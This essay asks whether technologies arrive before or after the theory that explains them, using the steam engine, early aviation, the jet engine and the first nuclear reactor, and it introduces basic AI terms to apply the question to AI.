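# Theory first or use first: how scientific understanding becomes working technology, and what the order implies for AI

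## Theory, technology and the two orders in which they arrive

A technology can arrive before or after the scientific theory that explains it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of English coal mines early in the eighteenth century, about a hundred years before physicists had a theory of how heat becomes work. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago used nuclear theory and trials with smaller stacks to calculate roughly how much uranium and graphite the first nuclear reactor would need before they started it in 1942.

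A technology is *theory-first* if a theory that predicts its behaviour existed before anyone put it to practical use, as with the nuclear reactor. It is *deployment-first* if practical or commercial use began before any theory could explain and predict its behaviour, as with the steam engine. A *predictive theory* lets a designer calculate what an untried design will do. A rule of thumb doesn't qualify, and neither does a long record of past trials, because such a record is little help with a machine unlike those already built. The order affects how people find improvements, how far ahead they can see the next one, and how much they can know about a hazard before it hurts somebody. The same questions now arise about artificial intelligence (AI).

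### Where the labels need care

Most devices draw on several bodies of knowledge at once, which makes them hard to sort into theory first or use first. Early work on the steam engine drew on physics, even though the engine is the usual example of practice without science. *Technology Development* (Gomory, 1983), a lecture by IBM's then director of research, begins the engine's history with the physicist Christiaan Huygens. Around 1680, Huygens tried to create a vacuum under a piston with gunpowder, so that the weight of the atmosphere would push the piston down. His assistant Denis Papin created the vacuum by condensing steam. Both men had sound knowledge of air pressure, but nobody had a theory of the whole engine from which a builder could calculate how much work a bushel of coal might yield.

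A good theory of a machine's parts can also leave it uncertain whether the whole machine will work. Gomory's example is the Josephson computer, a proposed machine whose circuits would work only near absolute zero. Physicists understood the exotic phenomena involved. But a large computer might hold 7 million elements and need 300 repairs in its lifetime, and every repair meant warming all the elements to room temperature and cooling them again. If each warming broke even one element, the machine would never run, and physicists could not tell from the theory of superconductivity whether that would happen.

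Building a technology before understanding it is also different from selling it before understanding it. Papin's small model engine worked in about 1690, but hardly anyone's life depended on it. Edgerton notes in *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, that photography became a trade long before there was any theory of the photographic process. A great many people were therefore using something that nobody could explain. The definitions above are based on use, so a device that someone builds by luck and keeps in the laboratory until a theory explains it counts as theory-first. Use does not have to mean sale, however. The cavity magnetron, which generates high-power radio waves, was in service before academics studied it.

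A theory does not have to be true to be useful. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, recalls that people drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria. Draining helped because it removed the mosquitoes' breeding grounds, but the same belief would have misled anyone who dealt with the smell and left the water standing. Electric lighting likewise works whether or not one accepts the ether, the invisible medium that James Clerk Maxwell assumed in his theory of electromagnetism, as an essay in The New Atlantis points out. A designer needs a theory that gives correct results for designs nobody has tried, which Maxwell's equations do and the theory of bad air does not.

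### Five dates and the lags between them

Arguments about how fast science becomes technology often go wrong because the two sides are timing different events. Five dates need separating:

- the *scientific result*, when someone observes or derives the phenomenon;
- the *predictive theory*, when designers can calculate from it;
- the *working device*, when one specimen functions, perhaps only in its makers' hands;
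- the *usable product*, when other people can obtain the thing and rely on it;
- *wide use*, when it has become ordinary.

*Translation lag* is the time from a scientific result to the first working device or product that depends on it. A figure for translation lag means little unless its author says whether it ends at the device or the product. *Adoption lag* is the time from the first usable product to wide use.

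Gomory thought outsiders regularly overlooked the step from device to product. He warned that a working device may need a couple of years of redesign before a factory can make it. He described a magnetic memory in which a tiny "bubble" had to jump a gap between two pieces of metal. The design had to work in production, where the gap might be 15 per cent off, the layer thickness 5 per cent and the magnetic field 8 per cent, all varying with temperature. In another case, only about 6 per cent of the complex parts made on a production line were usable. Engineers who took over the line and followed the same process got about 60 per cent. The production staff had been nicking parts, touching surfaces and putting screwdrivers into holes that were later used for precise positioning.

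Long waits can have other causes. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it was hard to build from cogs and axles, and few people outside astronomy wanted the calculations. Vacuum tubes later made such a machine practical, and the Second World War created demand for it. A technology's *bottleneck* is whatever is missing at a given moment, whether a theory, a material, a component, a market or a permission. After the first product appears, the bottleneck is often cost. New technologies are expensive because nobody has refined them yet, so according to Gomory they need a niche where they can survive while they improve. Coal mines provided that niche for the steam engine, and military buyers have provided it for many later devices.

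In a theory-first sequence, the predictive theory comes before the usable product. The five dates then follow the order of the list, unless someone got a device working in the laboratory before the theory arrived. In a deployment-first sequence, the predictive theory comes after the usable product, sometimes after wide use, and there may be no initial scientific result. Without one, the translation lag has no start date, so any average of translation lags covers only technologies that depended on an identifiable piece of science.

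### The linear model and its critics

The assumption that technologies normally begin in research is called the *linear model of innovation*. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) describes it as a sequence that starts with basic research, which seeks understanding without a particular product in view, continues through applied research and development, and ends with production and diffusion. *Invention, diffusion and linear models of innovation* (Godin, 2014) distinguishes this account of how inventions originate from a broader scheme, rooted in anthropology, in which an invention appears and then spreads. Adoption lag is a delay in that spread, and a society can invent quickly but adopt slowly, or the reverse.

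People usually associate the linear model with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that basic research is "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that a nation that relied on others for its basic science would be slow in industry and weak in trade (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 after years of debate over his proposal. Carnegie Science describes his plan for public funding, independent researchers and merit review as the template for American science policy for the rest of the century. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, also finds in the report the principle that basic research needs protection from practical aims, because applied work will otherwise drive it out.

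Whether Bush held the linear model is disputed. Edgerton, in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, says that the model is not in Bush's report, that academics invented it in the 1980s as an account of the past, and that no serious analyst believed it. Godin, presenting *The Linear Model of Innovation* at a seminar, dates the staged sequence to the 1940s and 1950s and credits it to W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one can divide innovation into stages for analysis, as Maclaurin did, without holding that every innovation passes through them. The model Edgerton describes makes stronger claims. It holds that basic research is the main source of technical innovation, that the process runs in sequence, and that the results are the main source of economic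 growth. Bush's remark about the pacemaker comes close to the first of these claims but does not commit him to a fixed sequence.

The stronger doctrine fits the historical record poorly. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote in 1991 that everyone knew the linear model was dead (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). Edgerton argues that universities often followed practice, since people flew before there was aeronautical engineering and made highly specialised metals before there was metallurgy. He adds that industrial firms pioneered the scientific study of photography, metals and semiconductors. According to The New Atlantis, the flying shuttle, the spinning jenny, the spinning mule and the puddling furnace, all from the Industrial Revolution, did not require the advanced science of the day. The chemist Joseph Black described Henry Cort as "a plain Englishman without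 Science", yet Cort developed the puddling process for turning pig iron into wrought iron.

These cases refute the claim that science always leads, but it sometimes does. Edgerton himself accepts that X-rays and atomic weapons came out of academic research. The order also depends on the period. The German chemical industry made research a systematic part of business in the nineteenth century, and American companies followed. Even within one field, the order can differ between devices. Edgerton says that solid-state devices existed before solid-state physics, while Gomory says that the transistor came out of a long build-up of solid-state physics. Both can be right, because radio operators were using crystal detectors decades before physicists could explain them, and the transistor came later. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) argues that some criticisms of the model are sound but many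 rest on loose readings and unwarranted assumptions. That seems fair, and it would be useful to identify the technologies that the model describes well enough.

### Knowing that and knowing how

The economic historian Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. *Propositional knowledge* is knowing that something is so, for example that DNA has a certain structure. *Prescriptive knowledge* is knowing how to do something, and its unit is the technique, a set of instructions like a recipe. A technique can succeed or fail, but it cannot be right or wrong as a proposition can. Patent law makes the same distinction by allowing patents on inventions but not on discoveries.

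Every technique has what Mokyr calls an *epistemic base*, the knowledge of nature on which it rests. The smallest possible base is just the knowledge that the technique works. People have found techniques with so small a base by accident or by trial and error. Other techniques require a much larger base. Mokyr writes that it is hard to imagine anyone stumbling on nuclear resonance imaging without a clue as to why it worked.

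A wide base also makes later progress easier. Someone who knows why a technique works can adjust it deliberately and avoid projects that cannot succeed. Postrel's *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity* quotes a passage in which Mokyr says that where nobody knows why things work, inventors waste resources on perpetual-motion machines and on making gold from base metals. If the base stays narrow, improvement tends to slow and may stop. In the last two centuries, however, the base has often widened after an invention appeared, sometimes because of it. Thermodynamics is the standard example, since engineers' need to understand and improve the steam engine stimulated the science.

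On this view the two orders differ by degree. A deployment-first technology goes into use on a base too narrow to support calculation, which is possible only if its minimum base is low. Techniques with a high minimum base have to wait for science, and even then a society may know enough to build something and never build it. Not everyone involved needs the knowledge. A doctor can prescribe aspirin without studying its biochemistry, as long as the people who design painkillers have access to what others have found.

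The framework's weak point is that nobody can determine a technique's minimum base in advance. Doing so means judging what trial and error could have found, and the historical record shows only what it did find. Mokyr's extreme cases are persuasive, but for a technology in the middle of the range, we can use the framework to ask what the minimum base is, not to calculate it.

### New science and repeated redesign

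Gomory asks where a technology's advances come from, whereas Mokyr asks what people know. Some technologies come from new science, when knowledge from one field suddenly enters another. The transistor brought solid-state physics into an industry that used vacuum tubes, and the atomic bomb drew little on earlier explosives. Gomory thought such breakthroughs were rare. Normally, engineers redesign a technology repeatedly, improving it a little each time, and the combined changes can be just as revolutionary. Memory chips, for example, held 16 bits in 1968, 1,000 four years later, and at least 64,000 by the early 1980s.

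How quickly a company redesigns its products can decide whether it leads its industry. In *Making Big Gains from Small Steps*, Gomory and Main (1990) compare two companies with products on sale in 1990, one that needs two years for each new version and one that needs three. The faster company is selling 1988 technology and the slower one 1987 technology, so the faster company has the technological lead even though neither has invented anything.

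Redesign is compatible with both theory-first and deployment-first technology, so descent from science and redesign do not correspond to the two orders. The transistor came out of physics, and semiconductor engineers then improved it by redesign, drawing on a good deal of theory. The mechanics who improved the steam engine worked the same way with far less theory. A theory-first technology may spend most of its life being redesigned. Theory can also mislead engineers at that stage. Early transistor makers chose germanium because electrons move faster in it than in silicon, but silicon replaced it almost completely because silicon grows a layer of oxide that protects the finished chip.

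### A few terms from AI

A *neural network* is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large network has many billions of them. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers during *training*. It repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to answer questions and write computer code. Engineers can write down every step of the arithmetic, but this knowledge of the parts is not enough by itself to predict what a trained network will do.

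## Improving a machine without a theory: the steam engine and the aeroplane

Atmospheric pressure drove Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam, so its fall lifted the pump rods at the other end. The engine was simple and robust, but it burned a great deal of coal because every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Colliery owners had coal at hand and could tolerate this, but it was harder for the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, whose coal came by sea from Wales.

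Engineers came to compare engines by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot for each bushel of coal. Newcomen's engines around Newcastle averaged about 5.6 million. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), the design hardly improved from about 1720 until the engineer John Smeaton worked on it half a century later. Smeaton built a small model engine and changed each component in turn until he found the best combination. His full-sized engine of 1772 reached 9.45 million. The engine he built at the Wheal Busy mine in Cornwall in 1775 replaced two older ones and gave more power than both together on roughly 60 per cent of the coal. According to Technics History's *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), the steam engine still had few uses beyond draining mines. Smeaton had found the best version of Newcomen's engine, but it still heated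 and cooled its cylinder at every stroke.

James Watt, instrument maker to the University of Glasgow, met the same problem in 1763, when the university asked him to repair a model Newcomen engine. *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (Baracca, 2023) describes his measurements, which showed that each stroke used about four times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The excess was condensing on cold metal. A hot cylinder would save that steam, but a good vacuum needed a cold one. Watt added a second vessel, always cold, where the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this *separate condenser* in 1769. According to *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001), his pumping engines first reached a duty of 18 million and later 26 million.

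### What Watt owed to Joseph Black

The case for treating the steam engine as a product of science rests largely on the condenser. Watt's friend Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, had discovered *latent heat*, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter and gives back when the steam condenses. The history magazine Distillations suggests that the discovery might have remained purely academic if Watt had not been working with Black. John Robison, who edited Black's lectures, went further and wrote that Watt had attended two courses of them and said he owed his improvements to Black's teaching. Black liked to think that his discovery had given Watt the idea for the condenser.

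Watt rejected all this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He says that he never attended the lectures and that, before he heard of latent heat, he had already measured how much water a pound of coal would evaporate, how much steam a small engine used per stroke and how much cold water it took to condense that steam. The last figure puzzled him because so little steam heated so much water, and Black explained why when Watt asked him. By Watt's account, the theory helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed but "did not lead to the improvements". He credited those to two plainer facts: cold bodies condense steam, and water in a vacuum boils at less than 100 degrees Fahrenheit, so a cylinder has to cool below that temperature on every stroke to give a good vacuum.

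Neither man was a neutral witness, since Watt was defending his reputation and Black wrote his statement that Watt was the "sole inventor" for a lawsuit over Watt's patent. The list of measurements is better evidence, and it gives a little support to each side. Watt found the waste before he knew the theory, but he found it by measuring quantities of heat, as Black and his fellow chemists did. He probably owed more to his contact with Black and to Black's methods than to the doctrine of latent heat.

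Even if Black deserved all the credit Robison gave him, the steam engine would still be a technology that was used before it was understood. Mine owners had already been buying engines for half a century, and nobody could calculate an engine's work from latent heat alone.

### Publishing the results in Cornwall

Watt's patent, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered almost any engine with a separate condenser. He and his partner Matthew Boulton charged Cornish mines a third of the value of the coal their engines saved, and refused to license rival improvements. They blocked Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed an engine in 1781 that used the same steam in two cylinders in succession. When the patent expired, the mine owners enjoyed their savings and neglected their engines. Pole reports a mean duty of 19.6 million for 17 of Watt's engines in Cornwall in 1793. Almost twenty years later,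 in 1812, the mean for 21 engines was slightly lower, at 19.3 million.

In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish the performance of every participating engine, and appointed one of them, Joel Lean, to collect the figures. His monthly report became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*. A counter in a locked box recorded the engine's strokes. Lean multiplied the load on the pumps by the length of the stroke and the number of strokes, then divided by the bushels of coal burned. He printed the result, called the engine's duty, beside the cylinder's dimensions, the load on the piston and a description of the engine, so readers could see which engines did best and how they differed from the rest.

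At about the same time, Richard Trevithick introduced high-pressure steam. His engine admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, then shut the valve and let the trapped steam expand, pushing the piston the rest of the way. In a letter that Grace's Guide reprints, Trevithick claimed a duty of 40 million for one such engine, nearly double that of any other in the county. He was selling engines and had a reason to exaggerate, but by 1817 the best engine in Lean's reports had exceeded 40 million.

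Progress after that came from many small changes. Engineers raised the pressure further, shut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced friction in the pumps. Nuvolari quotes Pole's remark that the changes were so gradual that it was hard to say who had made which improvement. Samuel Grose's system of insulation, introduced in 1826, stands out. The best reported duty rose from 45 million that year to 77 million in 1828.

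Rivals had good reasons to share such things. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked job by job, and a high place in Lean's tables advertised their skill. Most engineers stopped taking out patents. Nuvolari calculates in *Data for engineering design* that Cornish engineers held 9.4 per cent of British steam patents up to 1812 and 0.9 per cent from 1813 to 1852, when they built the most efficient engines in the country.

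It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from publication. High-pressure steam arrived in the same year or the next, copper mining was expanding, and each new engine gave engineers a chance to try something. Some of the early gain was recovery from neglect. One Boulton and Watt engine, at Stray Park, doubled its duty within three years of entering the reports. There is no similar region with Trevithick's engine but without Lean's reports to compare with Cornwall. But publication explains how dozens of separate engineers could build on one another's small improvements, which high-pressure steam alone does not.

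### From duty to efficiency

The engines' average duty rose from 19.3 million in 1812 to 48.7 million in 1838, and the best duty rose from 26.4 million in 1813 to 91.7 million in 1835. Historians often write that duty rose from about 20 million to about 90 million between 1810 and 1840, which compares an early average with a late best. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry*, considers Lean's reports a good basis for measuring the engines' performance.

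Thermal efficiency is the share of the coal's heat that ends up as useful work. To get it from duty, one divides by the total energy in a bushel of coal:

efficiency = duty ÷ (pounds of coal per bushel × heat per pound × 778)

Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers* gives a bushel of Welsh coal as 94 pounds for engine duty. Good Welsh coal yields about 14,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat per pound, a value assumed here because nobody measured the coal's heat content in each trial. One Btu equals 778 foot-pounds of work, so a bushel holds 94 × 14,000 × 778, or about 1,024 million foot-pounds. A duty of 20 million foot-pounds per bushel is therefore an efficiency of 2.0 per cent, and 90 million is 8.8 per cent.

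| Engines | Duty (millions) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcastle engines, average, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.5% |
| Smeaton's engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 0.9% |
| Best of Watt's time, Herland mine, 1798 | 27 | 2.6% |
| Cornish average, 1812 | 19.3 | 1.9% |
| Cornish average, 1838 | 48.7 | 4.8% |
| Cornish best, 1835 | 91.7 | 9.0% |

The figures are approximate. Nuvolari uses a bushel of 84 pounds, which would raise every efficiency by about an eighth. Lean also used the size of the pumps to calculate how much water was raised, so leaks did not lower an engine's score.

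No engine can turn all its heat into work. The greatest possible share is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc the temperature at which it gives heat up, both measured from absolute zero. Steam at 50 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure is at about 148°C, or 421 kelvin. With a condenser at 38°C, or 311 kelvin, the limit is 1 − 311/421, about 26 per cent. The best Cornish engines therefore achieved about a third of this limit. They did better measured against the heat in the steam alone, because much of the coal's heat went up the chimney.

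Watt's engines used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, at about 105°C, where the same formula gives a limit of 18 per cent. Higher pressure raised the limit by less than half, but the best duty more than tripled between 1798 and 1835, so most of the gain came from wasting less of the heat that was already available.

### What Carnot and the 1850s added

Lean could not have done this calculation. His tables ranked engines against one another, but nobody in Cornwall knew how far the best engine fell short of what was possible. When Watt inspected the Herland engine, which had a duty of 27 million, he declared it perfect and expected no further improvement. Forty years later, in 1838, the engineer G. H. Palmer used the caloric theory, which treated heat as an indestructible fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed 44 million. The average Cornish engine already exceeded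 that figure, but Palmer concluded that the Cornish reports were exaggerated.

Robert Armstrong, who defended the practice of Lancashire's engineers, also rejected the figures, calling them "gross exaggerations" in 1839. Lancashire mostly kept to Watt's low-pressure engine until the late 1840s, partly from fear of high-pressure boilers and partly because coal cost less there than in Cornwall. Nuvolari also blames the lack of any theory that could explain the saving. Good records persuaded people who knew the recorder, but an engineer in Manchester who had no explanation for the saving could take them for boasting.

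The French engineer Sadi Carnot had already published the better theory in 1824. He argued that heat does work only by passing from a hotter body to a colder one, and that the most work it can do depends on the two temperatures, whatever substance carries it. Engineers thought of a steam engine as a machine driven by pressure, so they had no reason to look to these temperatures. Carnot mistakenly thought that all the heat entering an engine came out again at a lower temperature, and so missed that some of it turns into work. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat* explains his mistake by comparison with a waterwheel, where all the water that enters also leaves. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s established how much work a unit of heat is worth. In the early 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, combined Joule's result with Carnot's principle, which gave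 the limit the form used above.

Thermodynamics showed designers the maximum efficiency an engine could reach, which trials could not have revealed, and where losses occurred. Whenever heat passes from hot steam to cold metal without moving anything, the engine loses work it could have done. This principle explains the benefits of Watt's condenser, Grose's insulation and Trevithick's expanding steam, which earlier engineers had found separately. Baracca sees an early form of it in Watt's patent, which calls for a cylinder as hot as the steam and a condenser as cold as its surroundings. But Watt gave no way to calculate how much work a difference in temperature could produce, and without that a designer had no basis for predicting how an engine that did not use steam would perform. By the 1890s Rudolf Diesel could make that calculation, and he started the design of his own engine from Carnot's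 ideal one, though practical difficulties forced him a long way from it.

All this came too late to help Cornwall in its best years. The duty of Cornish engines rose quickly until about 1846 and had reached diminishing returns before Clausius and Thomson published.

### Varying one parameter at a time

Smeaton's procedure is now called *parameter variation*. An engineer lists the features that define a device, such as the length and width of its blades, changes them systematically and measures the performance each time. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, studied the method in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). As Nuvolari summarises him, engineers use systematic data to get round the lack of a scientific account of how a device works. Early aviation, the source of Vincenti's main example, shows how much the method can achieve when engineers have part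 of a theory.

Wilbur and Orville Wright calculated lift by multiplying the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle, and a constant for the pressure of moving air. The constant, usually 0.005, came from a paper that Smeaton had published in 1759. The coefficients came from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. In 1901 the brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out from their own flights that the constant should be nearer 0.0033. Lilienthal's tables were sounder, but they recorded trials of one wing shape, and the Wrights had used them to predict the lift of a different, untried one.

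That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box about six feet long and tested well over a hundred miniature wings, several dozen of them in detail. A model took minutes to test, whereas a glider took a season to build and could kill its pilot. They learned that long, narrow wings produced more lift for the same drag, and their 1902 glider flew much as they expected. They then designed a propeller from the tunnel data by treating it as a wing moving in a spiral. In modern tests, reproductions of it have been around 75 per cent efficient, which is high for a first attempt.

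The brothers could not explain lift itself. Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia worked out the mathematics of lift on a wing section between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl's method for calculating the behaviour of a whole wing appeared only in 1918. The Wrights also had no theory of stability. Their 1903 machine was unstable and the pilot had to correct it constantly, which they had learned to do in hundreds of glides. Armies were flying aeroplanes in combat before designers could calculate a wing's behaviour from theory. The aeroplane was therefore also deployment-first, though its inventors could calculate far more than Newcomen could.

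The Wrights' method of predicting propeller performance was not accurate enough for a designer choosing between similar blades. From 1916 to 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University tested model propellers three feet across for the US government's aeronautics committee. They began with five features: the average angle of the blades, the way that angle changed from hub to tip, the blades' width, their outline and the shape of their cross-section. They tested all 48 combinations of three values for the first feature and two for each of the others. They could then see the effect of a feature by comparing two propellers that differed only in that feature.

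The results were useful only if they held for full-sized propellers, and Durand and Lesley did depend on theory for that. The physics of similarity implies that two propellers of the same shape have nearly the same efficiency if they advance the same number of diameters per turn, so one curve for each model could serve for many sizes and speeds. Designers could use the theory to apply the measurements, but not to work out which shape was best. Vincenti argues that the tests gave engineers reliable knowledge for choosing a propeller without first explaining the airflow, and that engineers did not regard this as second-rate science.

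### When trial is fast and when it stalls

Parameter variation works better in some fields than in others. In *On the uneven evolution of human know-how* (2003), the economist Richard Nelson asked why some practices have improved enormously and others, such as teaching, rather little. He attributed much of the difference to how people learn from experience. Progress is faster where they can experiment away from the job and trust the result to hold in practice, where they can tell reliably whether a change has helped, and where the practice is standard enough for others to copy. Strong science helps with all of this, but on Nelson's account a field can have these advantages before it has much theory.

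The wind tunnels fit his account closely. Cornwall fits it in an unusual way, because pumping engines were large and expensive and nobody built one as an experiment. Trials were affordable because the mines needed the engines anyway. The engines ran day and night, and Lean's reports turned their ordinary work into a long series of comparisons. Newcomen's engine had a clear purpose and plenty of users for fifty years before Smeaton, yet it barely improved, which suggests that people learn slowly from using a machine when nobody is measuring or comparing its performance.

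A clear measure also has a drawback. Duty measured only how well an engine used coal, so Cornish engineers concentrated on saving fuel. This suited mines where coal was expensive. Cotton mill owners also wanted smooth rotation and a low purchase price, and Lean's tables didn't help them judge either.

The number of combinations limits the method as well. Durand and Lesley could test every combination because they allowed so few values. Five values for each of the five features would have required 3,125 propellers. Changing one feature at a time, as Smeaton did, needs far fewer trials, but it can end at a design that no single change would improve, even though two changes together would. Cornish engineers had some protection against this because some of them, such as Arthur Woolf, kept building two-cylinder engines while most built single-cylinder ones. Nuvolari thinks this variety helped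 them search more widely.

However, Smeaton could have tested his model for years without arriving at the separate condenser, because a Newcomen engine doesn't have one and varying its existing parts would not add it. Watt found it by asking where the steam went, which took measurement and some knowledge of heat but no theory of engines. An engineer whose results have stopped improving may have reached a physical limit, or only the best that the current design can do. He cannot tell which from trials alone, and Watt himself guessed wrong about the engine at Herland.

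## Building a device from a theory: radio, nuclear fission, the transistor and the laser

An engineer with a good theory can sometimes predict a machine's limit before reaching it. In the late 1920s, propeller aeroplanes were getting faster every year and their propellers seemed to work well. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft as it circles the shaft, so it travels faster than the aircraft. If a propeller three metres across turns 1,500 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 720 kilometres an hour, its tips move round at 236 metres per second and forward at 200, for a combined speed of √(236² + 200²), or 309 metres per second. Sound travels at about 300 metres per second in the cold air at 10,000 metres. Near that speed, shock waves form on the blades and the propeller wastes much of the engine's power.

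In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant called this kind of forecast a *presumptive anomaly*. The existing system still works, but science implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a different system would do much better. Aerodynamic theory also suggested that streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than those of the day, and that engineers could make efficient turbines by shaping the blades like wings. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930. Hans von Ohain began work separately in Germany a few years later, and his engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939. Experiment deserves some of the credit, because wind-tunnel tests had already shown propeller sections losing lift at high speed, but propeller tests like Durand and Lesley's could only have led to a better propeller.

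Theory can also show that an effect is possible before anyone has produced it, rule out most designs on paper and let designers calculate how the rest will perform. Nuclear fission is the clearest example, though physicists still had to measure a great deal.

### From barium to a theory of fission

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. Among the products they found barium, whose atomic number is roughly half that of uranium. Over Christmas the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. A force like surface tension holds it together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. If the nucleus stretches far enough, the repulsion splits it.

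They could also explain the energy that fission releases. By the modern figures in Mumpower's *Nuclear fission* (2026), each of the roughly 236 particles involved ends up more tightly bound by about 0.9 million electronvolts, so one fission releases about 200 million. That is around a million times the energy of a typical chemical reaction. Within weeks, other laboratories had confirmed the discovery and found that fission also releases neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction.

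Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published a fuller theory in 1939. They calculated that a uranium nucleus needs roughly 6 million electronvolts to stretch to breaking point. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, or varieties of nucleus, with over 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, so when it absorbs another, even a slow one, the pairing of the odd neutron releases enough energy to split the nucleus. Uranium-238 gains less energy, so only a fast neutron will reliably split it. Physicists could therefore stop considering a bomb made from a large lump of natural uranium.

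The theory also let physicists predict the behaviour of a material that did not yet exist on Earth in any useful amount. According to *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019), they could easily deduce that plutonium-239, then unknown, would split as uranium-235 does. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, finds that scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany separately recognised plutonium's value for a bomb, probably before anyone had made any. In December 1940 Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge correctly predicted that a plutonium bomb would need a smaller sphere than a uranium one.

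### Measuring k

The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, continues at a steady rate if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. A reactor is *critical* when k is exactly 1. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.4 neutrons, but many escape through the surface or are absorbed by other nuclei.

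Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard planned to raise k by spacing lumps of uranium through a stack of graphite, which they called a pile. Neutrons slow down as they bounce off carbon nuclei, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A larger pile also loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. To find out whether the plan would work before building a full pile, Fermi's group put a neutron source near the bottom of a small stack, measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height, and calculated k for an infinitely large version of the same stack.

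Their first result, at Columbia University in September 1941, was 0.87, so even an infinite pile of that material could not have sustained a chain reaction. The group removed the metal cans around the uranium oxide, which were absorbing neutrons, and reached 0.918. Much of the remaining trouble came from impurities, especially boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a trace of it spoils graphite. German physicists failed to allow for such impurities, judged graphite unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi and Szilard knew how pure their materials had to be and asked manufacturers about contamination, and the National Carbon Company developed a purer grade of graphite. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, Fermi (1952) calls the supply of pure graphite and uranium probably the greatest single difficulty.

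By the autumn of 1942 the small stacks gave values above 1. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, reports 1.07 for graphite with uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for two versions with uranium oxide. In November Fermi's group began building the full pile in a court under the stands of a disused football ground at the University of Chicago.

The group used the growing pile to predict its critical size. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplied them. Every night the group left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured the radioactivity, A, that the neutrons had produced in it. If an infinite pile of the same material had a k of exactly 1, A would increase in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would stay constant. If k was greater than 1, R²/A would fall as the pile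 grew, reaching zero at the critical size.

| Layers completed | A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

Between layers 51 and 54 the ratio fell by 15.5, or about 5.2 a layer. At that rate it would reach zero after another 1.8 layers, close to the 56th. Fermi's own curve gave the same result, and the group stopped at the 57th.

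The earlier forecast, based on the small stacks, was less accurate. Smyth notes that the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the value of k measured in the small stacks was too low by only 0.003 or 0.004. But the average k of the material was only about 0.05 above 1, so even that error greatly changed the predicted size of the pile.

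### Why the reaction grew slowly

The group controlled the pile with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942, with all the strips out, k for the actual pile was about 1.0006. Every thousand neutrons in one generation therefore led to 1,000.6 in the next. The number of generations, n, needed to double the reaction follows from 1.0006ⁿ = 2:

n = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,155

Neutron generations are short. Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* uses a thousandth of a second as an illustration. At that rate, the pile's output would have doubled every 1.2 seconds and, in principle, grown more than a million billion times in one minute.

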